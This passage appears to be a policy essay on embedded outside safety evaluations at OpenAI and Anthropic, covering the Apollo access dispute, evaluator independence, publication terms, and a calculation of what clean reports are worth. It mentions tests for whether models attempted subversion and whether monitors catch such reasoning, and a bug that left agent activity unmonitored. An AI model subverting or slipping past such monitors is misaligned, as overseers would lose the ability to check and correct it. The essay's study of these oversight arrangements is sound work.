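OpenAI says embedded evaluations have no established standards yet. It also says that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators and that they can ask to speak to more staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

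The three dismissed researchers regard the pilot as a retreat from Altman's commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations in the pilot seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz says that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

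OpenAI is right that a pilot should start with a manageable scope. Anthropic's first embedded assessment involved one person looking at part of one system. But Altman had promised a level of access, not just progress towards it, so OpenAI has not kept the promise. Anthropic had given METR much more access a month earlier, so the lack of a common standard does not fully explain the shortfall.

#### The dispute over Apollo's access

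Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the arrangement. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had committed to, and had interpreted the assessment as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen of OpenAI replied that this was only the initial access and that Meinke had misrepresented it. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, as well as transcripts, monitors and staff, and could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

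The scope matters because Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The largest training run is a sensible place to look for evidence on the first claim, but it contains little evidence on the third, which concerns what models did when OpenAI's staff used them after training. Nightingale expects Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

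Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. Public complaint was one of the few ways Apollo could apply pressure. If the two organisations had agreed beforehand on somebody to rule on access, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Apollo could have appealed without risking the relationship by posting on social media.

### Who chooses, pays, publishes and acts

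There are now several definitions of an independent evaluator. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic asks for expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence from the company under review. The AI Evaluator Forum, an evaluators' body, has set minimum conditions, and *Embedded Assessments* adopts these and adds rules on reports and on what happens to their findings.

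Developers still choose their outside evaluators. Anthropic decides which organisations meet its four conditions, and OpenAI in many cases also approves the individual members of a team. The closest thing to an independent choice is the power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewers when it demands an external review of a Risk Report. Extending this power to embedded evaluators would be a modest and useful change.

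The forum's conditions rule out significant commercial ties and fees that depend on the findings. This stops a developer from paying extra for a good report, but it doesn't fully protect the evaluator in the invented example, who had a fixed fee but whose contract the developer could decline to renew. A small fixed fee might matter a great deal to a small organisation without counting as a significant tie. The law does not necessarily help, since Illinois's SB 315 has large developers retain their own auditors each year. Paying evaluators from a common fund would require the developers, or a government, to agree to contribute.

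*Embedded Assessments* also discusses rotating evaluators and making them wait before they join a developer they have assessed. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait one year before taking paid work with a bank they examined. The paper puts more weight on disclosing conflicts of interest, because so few people have the right expertise that strict exclusions would leave hardly any evaluators. That is a fair practical point, but experiments on advice have found that disclosure is the weaker remedy.

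The rules are most alike on publication. The forum wants evaluators to keep full editorial control. *Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed reports at least every three months, with narrow redactions and a statement of whether the redactions affect the conclusions. Such reports would also address the complaint in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards mention outside evaluators vaguely. Anthropic's terms for METR come close to this standard, but its lowest tier does not.

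*Embedded Assessments* includes the option of an exit clause, which lets a developer stop publication as long as the evaluator may reveal that a review took place. Suppose three of ten reviews produce bad reports and the developers withdraw from those three. The public sees seven good reports and three notices without findings, and can guess what the notices mean. It would see only the seven good reports if notices weren't compulsory.

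Nobody outside the company has the power to make it act. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that a named senior employee, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, be responsible for the company's response, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. It also proposes that the company publish which recommendations it accepts and why it rejects others. But at Anthropic, that officer is one of the two people who approve deployments, so the first person to receive bad news about a model may already have approved it. Copying each report to the trust from the start would avoid this.

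### Credibility without influence

Some critics think evaluators who depend on a developer's permission mainly improve its reputation. One commenter on the forum version of the Hugging Face report complained that OpenAI had demanded very restrictive terms and then taken full credit for an independent investigation.

A calculation shows when this criticism is right. Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden problem, and an evaluator would find it 80% of the time with broad access but 20% of the time with narrow access. Suppose also that neither evaluator ever reports a problem that isn't there.

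| Review | Chance of a hidden problem after a clean report |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Narrow access | 17% |
| Broad access | 5% |

A clean report after a narrow review is hardly better than no review. If the public treats the review as a broad one, the developer gets credit for a 5% risk when the real figure is 17%. The evaluator can prevent this only by saying prominently what it could not examine. The right to describe limits and redactions is therefore one of the most valuable terms in any agreement, and METR and Redwood lacked it in the summer pilot at OpenAI.

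Outside evaluators have prompted changes to companies' systems, but whether they change decisions is a separate question. Anthropic fixed a bug that had left some of its agents' activity unmonitored less than 24 hours after METR found it. A company has its own reasons to repair a broken monitor, though, and repairs seldom delay a launch by much. METR's public report on that first assessment describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had refused.

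Five days after METR published its review of Anthropic's estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic may already have been preparing the statement, so the timing does not prove that METR changed anyone's mind. But METR, an outsider with access to the private figures, had just made it harder for the company to argue that it had not met the threshold.

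Giving evaluators a legal right of access would make them less dependent on a developer's goodwill. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank, unlike an AI developer, can't ask its examiners to leave. Secure access does not guarantee influence, however. JPMorgan's regulator overlooked warnings in the bank's own reports, so evaluators also need someone with power over the company to read their findings.

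OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would give Transluce information on how OpenAI uses evaluation results when deciding whether to release models.
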